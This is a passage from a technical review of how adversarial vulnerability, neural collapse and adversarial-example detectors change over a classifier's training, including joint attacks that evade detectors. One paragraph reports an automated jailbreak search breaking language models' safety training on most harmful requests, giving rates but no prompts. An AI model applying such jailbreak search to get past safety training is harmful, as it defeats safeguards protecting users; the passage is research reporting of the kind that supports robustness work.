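Simon-Gabriel and colleagues ran their epoch-by-epoch measurements on CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 256 pixels per side. The network had eight convolutional layers with 64 channels each, and its filters were spread out to cover the same part of the image as at the original size. Vulnerability, the error rate under attack and the gradient norm on test images all followed test cross-entropy in the runs with little or no regularisation. They rose steeply after about 40 or 50 epochs, while clean test error kept falling.

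The rise in error under attack matters most here because an error rate, unlike cross-entropy, does not depend on the network's confidence. If clean error falls while error under attack rises, the attack must be turning more correct answers into wrong ones than before. A weak attack also could not easily produce this pattern, since large logits late in training tend to make gradient-based attacks understate a network's vulnerability.

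Two details limit how precisely one can read the curves. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues smoothed them with a moving average that keeps 90% of its previous value at each step, which delays turning points by several epochs. They also used a perturbation budget of only 0.5% of the pixel range, so the curves describe images already very close to the decision boundary.

That small budget may help to explain an apparent conflict between the two studies. On Fashion-MNIST the average distance was greatest after one epoch, whereas on enlarged CIFAR-10 vulnerability was lowest after several dozen. Differences between the datasets and networks could fully explain this, but the two measures can also lead to opposite conclusions about the same network. If half the images lie at a distance of 0.1 and half at 3, and further training moves them all to 1, the average distance falls from 1.55 to 1, which looks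 like a loss of robustness. Yet the share of images vulnerable to a budget of 0.5 falls from 50% to zero. A complete evaluation of a checkpoint would report the distribution of distances, or at least the attack's success rate at several budgets.

### Training images and test images

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that, even without regularisation, the gradient norm on training images fell steadily after about the first 50 epochs and became independent of image size. On test images it rose and stayed larger for larger images. Error, cross-entropy and the increase in loss under attack also kept falling on the training set. The researchers suggest that a network's gradients tend to return to their large initial size away from the training examples.

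On Fashion-MNIST, however, Mickisch and colleagues found that the boundary distances of training and test images both fell, with no significant difference between them. The difference between a loss gradient and a distance can explain much of this contrast. In a network with two classes, let $p$ be the probability of the correct class and $s$ the length of the gradient of the gap between the two logits. The loss gradient then has length $(1-p)s$, while the distance to the boundary is about $|\log(p/(1-p))|/s$. The invented values below show what happens if $s$ grows from 1 to 5 during training.

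| Image | $p$ | $s$ | Length of loss gradient | Distance to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training image, earlier | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| Same image, later | 0.999 | 5 | 0.005 | 1.4 |
| Misclassified test image, earlier | 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| Same image, later | 0.01 | 5 | 4.95 | 0.92 |

The loss gradient on the training image shrinks by a factor of twenty while the decision boundary moves closer to the image. On the misclassified test image, the loss gradient grows sevenfold while the distance to the boundary hardly changes. Small loss gradients on training images are therefore weak evidence that those images have become safe from attack.

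The architecture also affects how much the gradients grow during training. In a separate experiment on CIFAR-10, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained 20 networks with each of three ways of shrinking the image between layers. After training, the networks that averaged neighbouring values were the least vulnerable, with almost the same accuracy as the others. Yet their gradients had grown to about ten times their size at initialisation, while the networks that skipped pixels instead showed no such increase. A network whose gradients grow more during training can therefore still end up more robust than another.

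### Stopping at the lowest test cross-entropy

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that training past the lowest test cross-entropy makes networks more vulnerable. For each strength of regularisation, they compared the 20 epochs with the lowest test cross-entropy to the last 20 epochs of the same run. They present the results in graphs and give no percentages for either group, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

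The damage comes after the minimum of the test loss, which a practitioner can estimate from a validation set. In their introduction, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues instead place it after the minimum of the *training* loss, but the graphs in their appendix show that the training loss went on falling. They picked the early epochs using the same test images on which they then measured vulnerability, so a chance dip in the loss on those images could have improved both figures. With 20 epochs in each group, this probably matters little.

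The same comparison shows which measures an evaluator can rely on across checkpoints:

- Adversarial vulnerability and the drop in accuracy stayed almost exactly proportional, with the same ratio in early and late epochs. Switches from one wrong class to another, which only vulnerability counts, therefore did not create the late rise. The comparison does not cover the first few epochs, when such switches should be most common.
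- The gradient norm tracked the increase in loss under attack equally well at both stages. But the gradients at the images themselves were only about half as large as those in the surroundings that the attack explored. A first-order estimate from the clean image would be about two times too low, though it would still rank these checkpoints correctly.
- The relation between the increase in loss and the drop in accuracy shifted during training. A given increase in loss corresponded to a different number of lost predictions in early and late epochs, so the increase in loss alone is a poor guide to which checkpoint is more robust.

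### Natural corruptions follow a different course

In *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) reach a similar-sounding conclusion about a different kind of robustness, to natural corruptions such as noise, blur and changes of contrast. They compared the features that a ResNet-18 network computed from clean images with those it computed from corrupted versions. In the shallow layers, those nearest the input, the two sets of features were most alike early in training and then became less similar, with a steeper decline for more severe corruptions. Deeper layers showed no such trend.

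To test whether the early weights were useful, Yang and colleagues froze the shallow layers early on and let the rest of the network continue training. For a ResNet-50 trained for 90 epochs on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, this raised accuracy on corrupted images from 39.2% to 42.5%. Resetting the shallow layers to an earlier checkpoint and then training them very gently gave 43.1%. Clean accuracy often fell. In a version with dropout, a standard regularisation method, freezing lowered it from 76.3% to 73.9%.

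One of their own experiments casts doubt on the phrase "emerges early". They varied the epoch at which freezing began from 0 to 40 on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Every choice beat ordinary training, and earlier freezing worked slightly better. In their algorithm, freezing at epoch 0 leaves the shallow layers with their random initial weights. If random weights are enough to produce the benefit, the shallow layers need not have learned anything robust in the first epochs, and ordinary training may make them less robust from the start. High similarity between clean and corrupted features could also mean that the early features do not yet distinguish much between any inputs.

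None of this measures resistance to attack, because a corruption does not depend on the network, whereas an attacker uses the network's gradients to look for the worst direction. A network can therefore tolerate heavy fog or noise, which changes pixels by far more than the usual attack limit of 8/255, and still have a decision boundary very close to the input in a few directions. The two kinds of robustness are related, since Mickisch and colleagues cite work that estimates the size of the smallest adversarial perturbations from the error under Gaussian noise. But finding out whether vulnerability to attacks follows the same course as these feature similarities would require attacking the successive checkpoints.

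### Training efficiency and larger models

Liu, Sakuma and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Efficiency*, found that several ways of saving data and computation in training made networks more vulnerable, even though longer training may also do so. However, they did not vary the number of epochs within their image-classification comparisons, and they attacked only finished models.

In one comparison on CIFAR-10, the training images were ranked by an estimate of how much each helps the classifier. One ResNet-18 was trained on the 1,180 most helpful images and another on the 5,000 least helpful. Both reached a test accuracy of about 48% and a training accuracy of nearly 100%. Each network was then attacked with 40 steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255. Of the 40 successive images the attack produced, the network trained on the small set still classified an average of 1.33 correctly, compared with 3.85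 for the network trained on the large set. Networks can evidently differ in robustness even when their clean accuracy is equal on both training and test data.

Both networks trained for 300 epochs in batches of 128, but the network with the smaller training set received roughly 3,000 weight updates and the one with the larger set roughly 12,000. Since the images differed too, the result could reflect the data, the number of updates, or both.

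Liu and colleagues hypothesize that a network fine-tuned on little data may separate its training examples sooner and so spend more of its remaining updates increasing its confidence, in line with Soudry and colleagues' theory. In Liu and colleagues' test of fine-tuning, a network pre-trained on ImageNet scored 1.00 on the same PGD measure and one trained from scratch scored 3.58, both with a test accuracy of about 68%. Attacking the two runs at each epoch, and comparing them at equal times after they first fitted their training data, would test the hypothesis.

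The study also covers language models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. An automated search for prompts that break a model's safety training succeeded on 91.9% of harmful requests against a conventionally aligned 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, and on 100% and 99.0% against two models made with simpler reinforcement learning. These models were released separately, so the results do not show how any one model's vulnerability changed during training. Their training also differed in several ways, and Liu and colleagues describe the results as associations.

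The epoch-by-epoch evidence on attacks comes from small models, mostly image classifiers trained repeatedly on the same few tens of thousands of pictures. Developers usually pre-train large language models with far fewer passes over far more data, and the training loss stays well above zero. Pre-training may therefore hardly reach the late phase in which a network has fitted every example and mainly grows more confident. That phase could well occur when developers fine-tune on a small dataset for many epochs.

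## How outputs cluster during training and what this means for detectors

Training keeps changing a network after the network has classified every training image correctly. In the layer before the output, images of the same class come to produce nearly the same values, and the classes become evenly spaced. Several detectors use the values in this layer to identify adversarial inputs, so their results could also depend on when the classifier's training stops.

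### Four measures of neural collapse

The last layer of a classifier is linear. The layers before it turn an input $x$ into a list of numbers $h(x)$, its features, and the logit for class $c$ is $w_c \cdot h(x) + b_c$. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) tracked the features of training images over 300 or 350 epochs, using three kinds of network and seven datasets. They focused on what they call the terminal phase of training, which starts when the training error first reaches zero. (In practice they used a training accuracy of 99.9%, or 99.6% on ImageNet, because mislabelled images can make perfect accuracy unattainable.) In this phase the features approached a simple limit, which they named neural collapse.

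Let $\mu_c$ be the mean feature vector of the training images in class $c$, $\mu_G$ the mean over all training images, and $m_c = \mu_c - \mu_G$ the position of class $c$ relative to that overall mean. With $C$ classes, neural collapse consists of four trends:

- NC1, variability collapse: the features of each class gather at their mean, so $h(x) \to \mu_c$ for every training image $x$ in class $c$.
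- NC2, even spacing: the class means become equally long, $\|m_c\| - \|m_{c'}\| \to 0$, and every pair forms the same angle, $\cos(m_c, m_{c'}) \to -1/(C-1)$.
- NC3, self-duality: the weights of the last layer line up with the class means, $w_c/\|w_c\| - m_c/\|m_c\| \to 0$.
- NC4, nearest centre: the network ends up predicting whichever class has the closest mean, $\arg\max_c\,(w_c \cdot h + b_c) \to \arg\min_c \|h - \mu_c\|$.

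The angle in NC2 is the largest that all pairs of classes can have at the same time. It is 180 degrees for two classes, 120 for three, about 96 for ten and just over 90 for a hundred.

The spread in NC1 has to be measured relative to the spread between class means, because halving all the features would halve the spread without separating the classes any better. *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (Su, Zhang, Tsilivis and Kempe, 2023) therefore uses $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\Sigma_W)$, where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of the features around their own class means, $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the class means, and the dagger marks a generalised inverse. With a single feature and two class means at −1 and +1, this equals the variance within a class, which is 0.64 for a standard deviation of 0.8 and 0.01 for a standard deviation of 0.1.

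### Early and late in training

Early in training, the features of each class form a broad cloud, and the clouds overlap. Papyan and colleagues trained a VGG network, a plain stack of convolutional layers, on CIFAR-10 and plotted the features of twenty images from each of three classes at epochs 2, 16, 65 and 350. Over these epochs, the features move closer to their class means, and the means become more evenly spaced.

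Zhang and Meng (2024), in *Quantum-inspired analysis of neural network vulnerabilities*, drew a similar sequence for predictions. They trained a three-layer convolutional network on MNIST for 50 epochs and used t-SNE to map the test images onto a plane. For epochs 1, 21 and 41, they shaded the region where the network predicted the digit 8. The region shrank until it roughly covered the actual 8s, while attacked images drifted further from it. The map can't show how large the region is in the space of images, because t-SNE keeps neighbouring points together but does not preserve distances or areas.

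Zhang and Meng explain the pattern by analogy with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, as $\Delta x_i\,\Delta p_i \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$. They rescale the loss so that its square integrates to one, like a wave function, and take $\Delta x_i$ as the spread of the $i$-th input and $\Delta p_i$ as the spread of the corresponding gradient. They argue that if training reduces $\Delta x_i$, then $\Delta p_i$ must increase and the network becomes easier to attack. But the inequality only sets a lower bound. If $\Delta x_i$ falls from 2 to 1, the smallest possible $\Delta p_i$ rises from 0.25 to 0.5, so a network where $\Delta p_i$ was already 3 need not change. The same kind of inequality holds for any suitably smooth and normalised function, including the loss of an untrained network. Zhang and Meng's estimates for networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 are better evidence. They report a trade-off between the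 two quantities over 50 epochs, which was clearer for features than for pixels.

Most measurements of neural collapse use training images, and test images collapse far less. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) reports this for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and Su and colleagues reproduced it. Misclassified images alone are enough to prevent full collapse. Suppose the training means of two classes lie at −1 and +1, and every test image lands exactly on one of them, but 5% land on the wrong one. The test images of the positive class then have a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.44.

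The nearest-centre rule can carry over to test images well before training ends. *Explaining Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks from Clustering Effect Perspective* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured how often the closest class centre in each layer of a ResNet-18 gives a CIFAR-10 test image's correct class. It covered three kinds of adversarial training at epochs 40, 80, 120 and 160. In the standard kind, the network's clean accuracy rose from 67.1% at epoch 40 to 81.0% at epoch 160. At all four epochs, the rule's accuracy increased with depth until it was close to the network's own. This does not show that the clusters were tight, since broad clusters with the same centres can produce the same classifications.

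### Attacked images jump to another cluster

After Papyan and colleagues measured clean images, Su and colleagues investigated how an attack affects the clusters. They trained a VGG network and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 400 epochs, three times in each setting. The learning rate fell tenfold at epochs 100 and 150, which left 250 epochs of late training. They computed the four measures for clean training images, for the same images with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 8/255, and for images attacked with ten steps of PGD at the usual budget of 8/255. They recomputed the attack against the current network for each measurement.

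In the ordinarily trained networks, Su and colleagues found that the outputs for clean images collapsed into tight, evenly spaced clusters, as expected. Random noise weakened this pattern slightly, but the attack destroyed it. When grouped by true class, the outputs for attacked images were neither tightly clustered nor evenly spaced. Smaller attacks, at 2/255 and 4/255, disrupted the pattern less.

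When Su and colleagues instead grouped the attacked images by the class that the network now predicted, the mean of each group pointed in almost the same direction as the mean of clean images of that class. They call this cluster leaping. The attack only raises the loss for the true class, so it could have left the features between the clusters.

An untargeted attack sends many images to some classes and few or none to others, which distorts the measures. Su and colleagues therefore also ran a targeted attack that pushed images from each class towards the next class in the list, and those from the last class towards the first. It succeeded on every image. The directions of the group means became evenly spaced and matched the weights of the last layer, but the lengths of the means stayed unequal and the spread within each group did not stabilise.

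Su and colleagues say in their introduction that attacked images land almost exactly on the target class's mean. Their measurements support a weaker claim, that the *average* attacked image lies in the direction of that mean. Individual images can still be at unusual distances from the centre, which a detector might pick up.

The jump happens mainly in the later layers. In the early layers of the fully trained networks, attacked images clustered about as well as clean ones. A simple classifier that chose the nearest class centre in those layers got around 40% of the attacked images right, while the networks' own accuracy on them was close to zero. But the attack targeted the final output, so it was only a transferred attack on the early layers. The 40% accuracy therefore does not show that these layers would withstand an attack designed for them. Jin and colleagues describe an attack on intermediate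 layers that does disrupt the clustering, even in adversarially trained networks.

### Robust networks with and without collapse

Su and colleagues also trained both networks adversarially until they classified every training image correctly, clean or attacked. The clean images and the attacked images each formed a set of clusters, and the centres of the two sets ended up in the same places. The attacked images stayed more spread out around the centres.

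The angle between matching clean and attacked centres first grew and then shrank. Su and colleagues suggest that early in training, before clear clusters exist, an attack can't move features far from their class mean. As the clean clusters form, attacks succeed more often and the angle widens. It narrows again once the network has learned to classify the attacked images too. Someone who measured the angle only halfway through training would therefore wrongly conclude that adversarial training drives the two sets of clusters apart.

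Other robust networks don't collapse in this way. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, minimises

$$L_{CE}(f(x), y) + \beta\, L_{KL}(f(x), f(\bar{x})).$$

The first term is cross-entropy on the clean image $x$. The second, weighted by $\beta = 6$, measures how much the predicted probabilities change on an attacked version $\bar{x}$. Su and colleagues trained until both terms were close to zero, but the collapse measures for clean and attacked images remained about ten times as high as with ordinary adversarial training, and the class means did not become evenly spaced. Tight, evenly spaced clusters are therefore not necessary for robustness, at least on the training images.

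All of these clusters are weaker on test images. Su and colleagues found even less collapse on test images after robust training than after ordinary training. Attacked test images formed no regular arrangement, and the networks classified fewer than 40% of them correctly. Robust accuracy on test images also rises and then falls during adversarial training, and measuring the collapse on training images does not detect this.

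*Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models* (Bai, Yan and colleagues, 2021) uses "clustering" in a different sense, to mean that related *classes* lie close together. After 200 epochs of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the centres of the animal classes were closer to each other than to those of the vehicle classes. This grouping was less clear after ordinary training. In full neural collapse, by contrast, the centre of the cat class is as far from that of the dog class as from that of the truck class. The two results may describe different stages of training, since Su and colleagues trained for twice as long and until the network fitted every attacked training image. Neither group tracked the animal and vehicle centres over time, which would be needed to confirm this.

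### Whether clustering causes vulnerability

Papyan and colleagues argue that collapse makes a network more robust, and report that adversarial robustness improved during the terminal phase. But Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that vulnerability increased late in training, and Mickisch and colleagues found that images kept moving closer to the decision boundary. Differences in training may explain part of the conflict. Papyan and colleagues used weight decay, a penalty on large weights, whereas Simon-Gabriel and colleagues saw vulnerability rise late in networks with little or no regularisation. Papyan and colleagues also tried up to 25 learning rates per network and dataset and kept the run with the lowest test error in its last epoch, which could favour runs that happened to benefit from late training.

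If the means of ten classes are evenly spaced and each has length $r$, they are $1.49r$ apart, so the features of a fully collapsed image must move about $0.75r$ to reach the boundary with another class. How far the input must move also depends on how strongly the features respond to it, and none of the four measures limits that response.

Clusters can tighten without any change in vulnerability. Suppose a network has one input, $x$, and one feature, $\tanh(kx)$, an S-shaped function that becomes steeper as $k$ grows. The network predicts the positive class whenever the feature is above zero, and the inputs of that class lie between 0.5 and 1.5. With $k = 1$, their features range from 0.46 to 0.91. With $k = 5$, they all lie between 0.987 and 1, an almost complete collapse. The boundary is at $x = 0$ in both cases, so every input is as easy to attack as before.

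Several findings also suggest that clustering often accompanies vulnerability without causing it:

- Random networks are already vulnerable, although training has not yet formed any clusters.
- Neural collapse occurs even when the training labels are random, as *On the Implicit Bias Towards Minimal Depth of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) notes. It therefore does not show that a network has learned anything useful about new images.
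- TRADES makes networks more robust without collapse, while ordinary training produces collapse without robustness.

Even the supposed benefit to accuracy lacked a rigorous theoretical explanation, according to *Towards Demystifying the Generalization Behaviors When Neural Collapse Emerges* (2023).

A test for a causal effect would change the clustering and keep the rest of training fixed. Jin and colleagues came closest to this when they added a penalty to adversarial training for intermediate-layer features that stray from their class centre. They report better resistance to attacks, especially those aimed at intermediate layers. But holding attacked images near the correct centre is itself a form of robust training, so the result does not show that tighter clusters of *clean* images would help.

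### How feature-based detectors work

A feature-based detector scores how unusual each input's features are and flags the input if the score crosses a threshold. Common scores use density, local dimension or a scaled distance.

Feinman and colleagues proposed a density score, which Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested along with nine other detection methods. If the network assigns an input $x$ to class $t$, and $X_t$ is the set of training images from that class, the density is

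$$\mathrm{KDE}(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{s \in X_t} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|h(x)-h(s)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Training images whose features are close to the input's add nearly one to the sum, and distant ones add almost nothing, where $\sigma$ sets the distance scale. The detector flags inputs with low density.

The local-dimension score asks how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. On a flat surface, doubling the radius around a point quadruples the number of neighbours, and in three dimensions it multiplies the number by eight. A standard estimate uses the distances $r_1 \le \dots \le r_k$ from $x$ to its $k$ nearest neighbours:

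$$\widehat{d}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}.$$

An input beside a cluster has many neighbours at nearly the same distance, which makes the estimate large. The detector treats a large estimate as a sign of an attack.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input is from a class mean in units of the usual spread:

$$M_c(x) = \sqrt{(h(x)-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma_W^{-1}\,(h(x)-\mu_c)}.$$

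With one feature, the Mahalanobis distance is the distance to the class mean divided by the standard deviation. The detector takes the smallest Mahalanobis distance over all classes and flags the input if it is large. Neural collapse drives the within-class covariance towards zero, and the formula uses the inverse of that covariance, so the score is very sensitive to the classifier's training stage. If the covariance becomes nearly singular, the inverse is also hard to compute accurately.

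A simpler detector, from *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve, 2019), uses only the top logit. It flags an input when this logit lies far above the usual range for the predicted class. The threshold is $Q_3 + k\,(Q_3 - Q_1)$, where $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ are the quartiles for correctly classified training images and $k$ controls how strict the test is. The detector catches attacks that keep raising the logit after the network is fully confident, but an attacker can avoid it by stopping sooner.

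Some older detectors do poorly in recent comparisons. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) reports the probability that a detector ranks a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 50% is chance. On CIFAR-10, a local-dimension detector not trained on PGD scored 61.3% against that attack. Two nearest-neighbour detectors scored 51.2% and 54.5%.

Yun and colleagues' own detector reconstructs the features of intermediate layers from those of the last layer and checks for large errors. It also measures how much the output changes when the image is slightly transformed. They found that an attack's effect on the features tends to grow sharply at a few points in the network, which agrees with Su and colleagues' finding that the jump happens in later layers. The detector scored 99.99% against AutoAttack when the attack was not adapted to evade it.

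### How the classifier's stage can change detection

Suppose the feature values in each class are normally distributed, with class means at −1 and +1, and an attack moves an image's feature 0.5 away from its class mean. If the standard deviation within each class is 0.8, as it might be early in training, the shift is about 0.6 standard deviations, and more than half of clean images lie at least that far from their class mean. If the standard deviation is 0.1, as it might be late in training, the same shift is 5 standard deviations, and fewer than one clean image in a million lies that far out.

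A threshold of 1.96 standard deviations would flag 5% of the clean images. Early in training, the midpoint between the two classes is only 1.25 standard deviations from either mean, so the detector would never flag an input between the means. Late in training, it would flag everything between −0.80 and +0.80. But if an image from the positive class produces an output of −0.95, the classifier gets it wrong and the detector does not flag it, because that output is only half a standard deviation from the negative class's mean.

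The result for the late classifier also depends on which images are used to measure the spread of outputs. If the standard deviation is 0.1 on training images but 0.3 on new ones, a threshold based on the training images flags about 51% of clean new images. Setting the threshold on held-out images brings the rate back to 5%, but the detector then flags only outputs between −0.41 and +0.41. Using training images alone would therefore make a late classifier's detector look much more precise than it is.

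These figures assume that an attack shifts the feature by the same amount at both stages, but the same change in the input produces a different shift in a steeper network. In the earlier $\tanh(kx)$ example, suppose negative-class inputs lie between −1.5 and −0.5, and the attack moves an input from 0.5 to −0.3.

| Steepness | Features of clean negative class | Feature of attacked input | Gap to that cluster | Gap in cluster widths |
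|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k = 1$ | −0.91 to −0.46 | −0.29 | 0.17 | 0.4 |
| $k = 5$ | −1.00 to −0.987 | −0.91 | 0.08 | 6 |

In the steeper network, the attacked input lands closer to the wrong cluster, as in cluster leaping, but it is much further away relative to the cluster's width. A detector with a fixed distance threshold might therefore do worse at the later stage, while one that adjusts for spread might do better. Su and colleagues report the directions of the average features but not the distances of individual images relative to the clean spread, so their evidence doesn't show which of these outcomes occurs.

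The other scores respond to the classifier's training stage in different ways. With a fixed $\sigma$, the density of clean training images rises as their features draw together, so a threshold set earlier in training becomes too lenient. The local-dimension estimate depends only on ratios of distances, so it does not change if all the features shrink by the same factor. It rises if the clusters tighten while an attacked input stays the same distance from them. For example, the estimate is about 1.4 when the distances to an input's neighbours are spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.9, and about 5.3 when they are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6.

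Logit thresholds also become outdated, because logits keep growing during training. Ozbulak and colleagues found that the distributions of top logits differ widely between datasets, classes and architectures, so they compute a separate threshold for each class of each network. Checkpoints of the same network may also differ. If the quartiles are 10 and 14 and $k$ is 3, the threshold is 26. If later training multiplies every logit by 1.5, a newly fitted threshold would be 39. Assuming the logits are normally distributed, the old threshold would then flag about 4% of clean images instead of almost none.

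All these effects on detection are inferences from the scores and from how features change during training. Yun and colleagues kept the target classifier fixed in their detector experiments, so they didn't measure how detection changes from one checkpoint to the next. Measuring this directly would require refitting and testing the same detector at several checkpoints of one classifier.

### The detector's own training

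Some detectors are themselves neural networks, and their training also has a stopping point. Metzen and colleagues attach a small network to an intermediate layer of the classifier and train it to separate clean from attacked images. When Carlini and Wagner rebuilt this detector for a CIFAR-10 classifier, it recognised 99% of the images from simple attacks such as FGSM. Against the stronger Carlini-Wagner attack, their best version caught 81% of attacked images but wrongly flagged 28% of clean ones. Carlini and Wagner found the detector difficult to train and highly sensitive to the optimiser, the settings and the initial weights. A detector may therefore score poorly because it was not trained well, or score well because the attack was weak.

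The performance of a detector trained on attacked images also depends on how those images were made. In Yun and colleagues' comparison on ImageNet, the local-dimension detector scored 98.1% against PGD when its training included PGD, but 52.6% when it did not. Attacked images made against an early checkpoint may land in different parts of the feature space from those made against the final network, so they could plausibly cause a similar mismatch, though this too is an inference.

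Yun and colleagues fit their own detector only to clean images, so they do not need to choose an attack, but its auxiliary parts still need 50 epochs of training for each classifier. They calibrate the threshold on clean images that were not used to fit the score. To flag at most a share $\alpha$ of future clean images on average, they sort $n$ scores and use the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. With 999 scores and $\alpha = 0.05$, this is the 950th. The guarantee holds only if future clean images resemble the calibration images, and Yun and colleagues call for recalibration whenever the classifier, the data or the preprocessing changes. A later checkpoint of the same network is a changed classifier, so it would also require recalibration.

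### Attacks on the classifier and detector together

An attacker who knows about a detector will try to fool it at the same time as the classifier. Carlini and Wagner combine the two into a single network with an extra class that stands for "adversarial". With classifier logits $Z_F$, a detector score $Z_D$ that is positive when it flags the input, and $N$ ordinary classes, the combined logits are

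$$G(x)_i = \begin{cases} Z_F(x)_i & \text{for } i \le N,\\ (Z_D(x)+1)\,\max_j Z_F(x)_j & \text{for } i = N+1.\end{cases}$$

As long as the largest ordinary logit is positive, the combined network predicts the extra class exactly when the detector flags the input. An attack that makes the network predict a wrong *ordinary* class therefore fools both the classifier and the detector. Against Metzen and colleagues' detector, this attack produced images that fooled both, while the average $\ell_2$ change rose only from 0.169 to 0.227. People still could not tell the images from the originals.

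For the density detector, Carlini and Wagner added a penalty for low density to the attack's loss. This also worked on MNIST, although the average change rose from 2.05 to 3.81, large enough for people to begin to notice. On CIFAR-10 they did not need the penalty, because in 80% of cases the attacked image already had a higher density than the original, even though the attack took no account of the detector. Cluster leaping may help explain this, because the detector compares the attacked image with clean images of the class the network now predicts.

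A joint attack can fail because its loss is badly chosen. In Carlini and Wagner's first attack on a detector based on random dropout, the detector still flagged 60% of the attacked images. Its score varied on such a different scale from the logits that no single constant could balance fooling the classifier against evading the detector, so they switched to another loss. Attacks on a Mahalanobis detector might run into the same problem late in training, because a within-class spread close to zero makes the score very large for any input even slightly away from the class mean. An evaluator could then mistake a failed attack for a strong detector.

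Joint attacks remain effective against recent detectors. Yun and colleagues attacked their own with PGD at a budget of 8/255, minimising

$$-L(x+\delta, y) + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{score}(x+\delta),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how hard the attack tries to avoid detection. At a threshold meant to flag 5% of clean images, the attack failed on only 20.7% to 23.4% of images, depending on $\lambda$. It counted as successful only if it fooled the classifier and escaped detection. These percentages cover only images that the network classified correctly before the attack.

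The two goals conflicted. In 99.8% of 1,000 attacked images, the direction that most increased the classification loss also made the reconstruction errors more suspicious. Combined with an adversarially trained classifier, the detector resisted the same joint attack on 93.3% to 93.6% of images at the 5% threshold. Yun and colleagues caution that stronger attacks and repeated restarts could lower these figures.

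## Adversarial examples transferred between checkpoints

White-box tests require new adversarial examples for every checkpoint. It takes less compute to generate the examples on one checkpoint and test all the others on the same altered images. Each checkpoint's result then depends partly on its robustness and partly on how closely it resembles the checkpoint used to generate the examples.

### What a transfer test measures

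The first-order formula for the loss separates the two influences. Let $g_i$ be the loss gradient of checkpoint $i$ with respect to the input. An $\ell_2$ attack on checkpoint $i$ with a small budget $\epsilon$ moves the image along $g_i$, which changes the loss of another checkpoint $j$ by about

$$\epsilon\,\|g_j\|\cos(g_i, g_j).$$

The length $\|g_j\|$ measures how sensitive checkpoint $j$ is to a perturbation in its own worst direction. The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

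Suppose $g_i$ has length 1, and a later checkpoint's gradient has length 2 and a cosine of 0.3 with $g_i$. The old perturbation raises the later checkpoint's loss by 0.6 times as much as it raised checkpoint $i$'s loss. A new attack on the later checkpoint would raise its loss by twice as much as the old perturbation raised checkpoint $i$'s. The transfer test would therefore make the later checkpoint look more robust than checkpoint $i$, although it is more vulnerable.

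This problem arises when the surrogate stays fixed and the target changes. If the target stays fixed and the surrogate changes, $\|g_j\|$ is constant, and the test compares how effective the attack directions from different surrogates are. Experimenters have used the first design to study the robustness of overfitted networks and the second to find better surrogates.

### An apparent benefit of overfitting

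Pedraza, Deniz and Bueno (2021) kept the adversarial examples fixed to find out how overfitting affects robustness. They extended an earlier study that reported that overfitted models resist adversarial examples better but do worse on new data. That study measured robustness only at the first and last epochs and had no comparison network trained without overfitting, so a difference between those two epochs could come from overfitting or from learning the task.

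The 2021 experiments used LeNet, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and STL-10. STL-10 also has ten classes, but its images are larger (96 pixels per side) and only 5,000 are for training. Pedraza and colleagues split the training data into five folds and trained five times, holding out a different fold for validation each time.

In the normal regime, validation accuracy rose along with training accuracy for 35 epochs. The overfitted regime used the same architecture with a higher learning rate, 0.0024. Its validation accuracy peaked after about five or six epochs and then declined, while training accuracy kept rising.

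In each run, they took the snapshot from the epoch with the best validation accuracy and used the Carlini-Wagner attack, FGSM and PGD to alter test images that it classified correctly. They then tested the snapshots from the other epochs on these altered images, excluding roughly the first five epochs because the models were not yet stable.

In normal training, the success rate of the Carlini-Wagner examples rose as test accuracy improved. In the overfitted regime, the rate levelled off at about 50–60%. FGSM and PGD examples fooled the networks consistently in both regimes. Pedraza and colleagues concluded that a network becomes less robust as it generalises better, and that overfitting makes it more robust.

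Both Carlini-Wagner curves could instead reflect how close each snapshot was to the one used to make the adversarial examples, which came from the best epoch. In normal training, the best epoch was usually the last, so later snapshots were closer to it. In the overfitted regime, it was usually between the fifth and the tenth, and further training moved the network away from it. If the examples worked best on similar networks, success would rise during normal training and fall from its peak in the overfitted regime. All three attacks did succeed most often at the epoch on which the examples were made.

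Carlini-Wagner examples are especially sensitive to such changes because their minimal perturbations move the image barely across the decision boundary. Suppose the boundary is at a distance of 1 from an image and the attack stops at 1.01. If later training is equally likely to move the boundary to 0.8 or 1.2, the old example fails half the time, although the average distance is still 1. A success rate near 50% is therefore compatible with no gain in robustness. Pedraza and colleagues note that small changes in the boundary can make these examples fail.

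FGSM and PGD change images more than Carlini-Wagner does. On CIFAR-10, the average $\ell_2$ change was 8.9 for FGSM and 8.1 for PGD, compared with 0.43 for Carlini-Wagner. But the FGSM and PGD budget in these tests was too large to reveal much. It allowed every pixel value to change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly ten times the usual 8/255. When almost every attack succeeds at every epoch, the success rate can't distinguish more robust networks from less robust ones.

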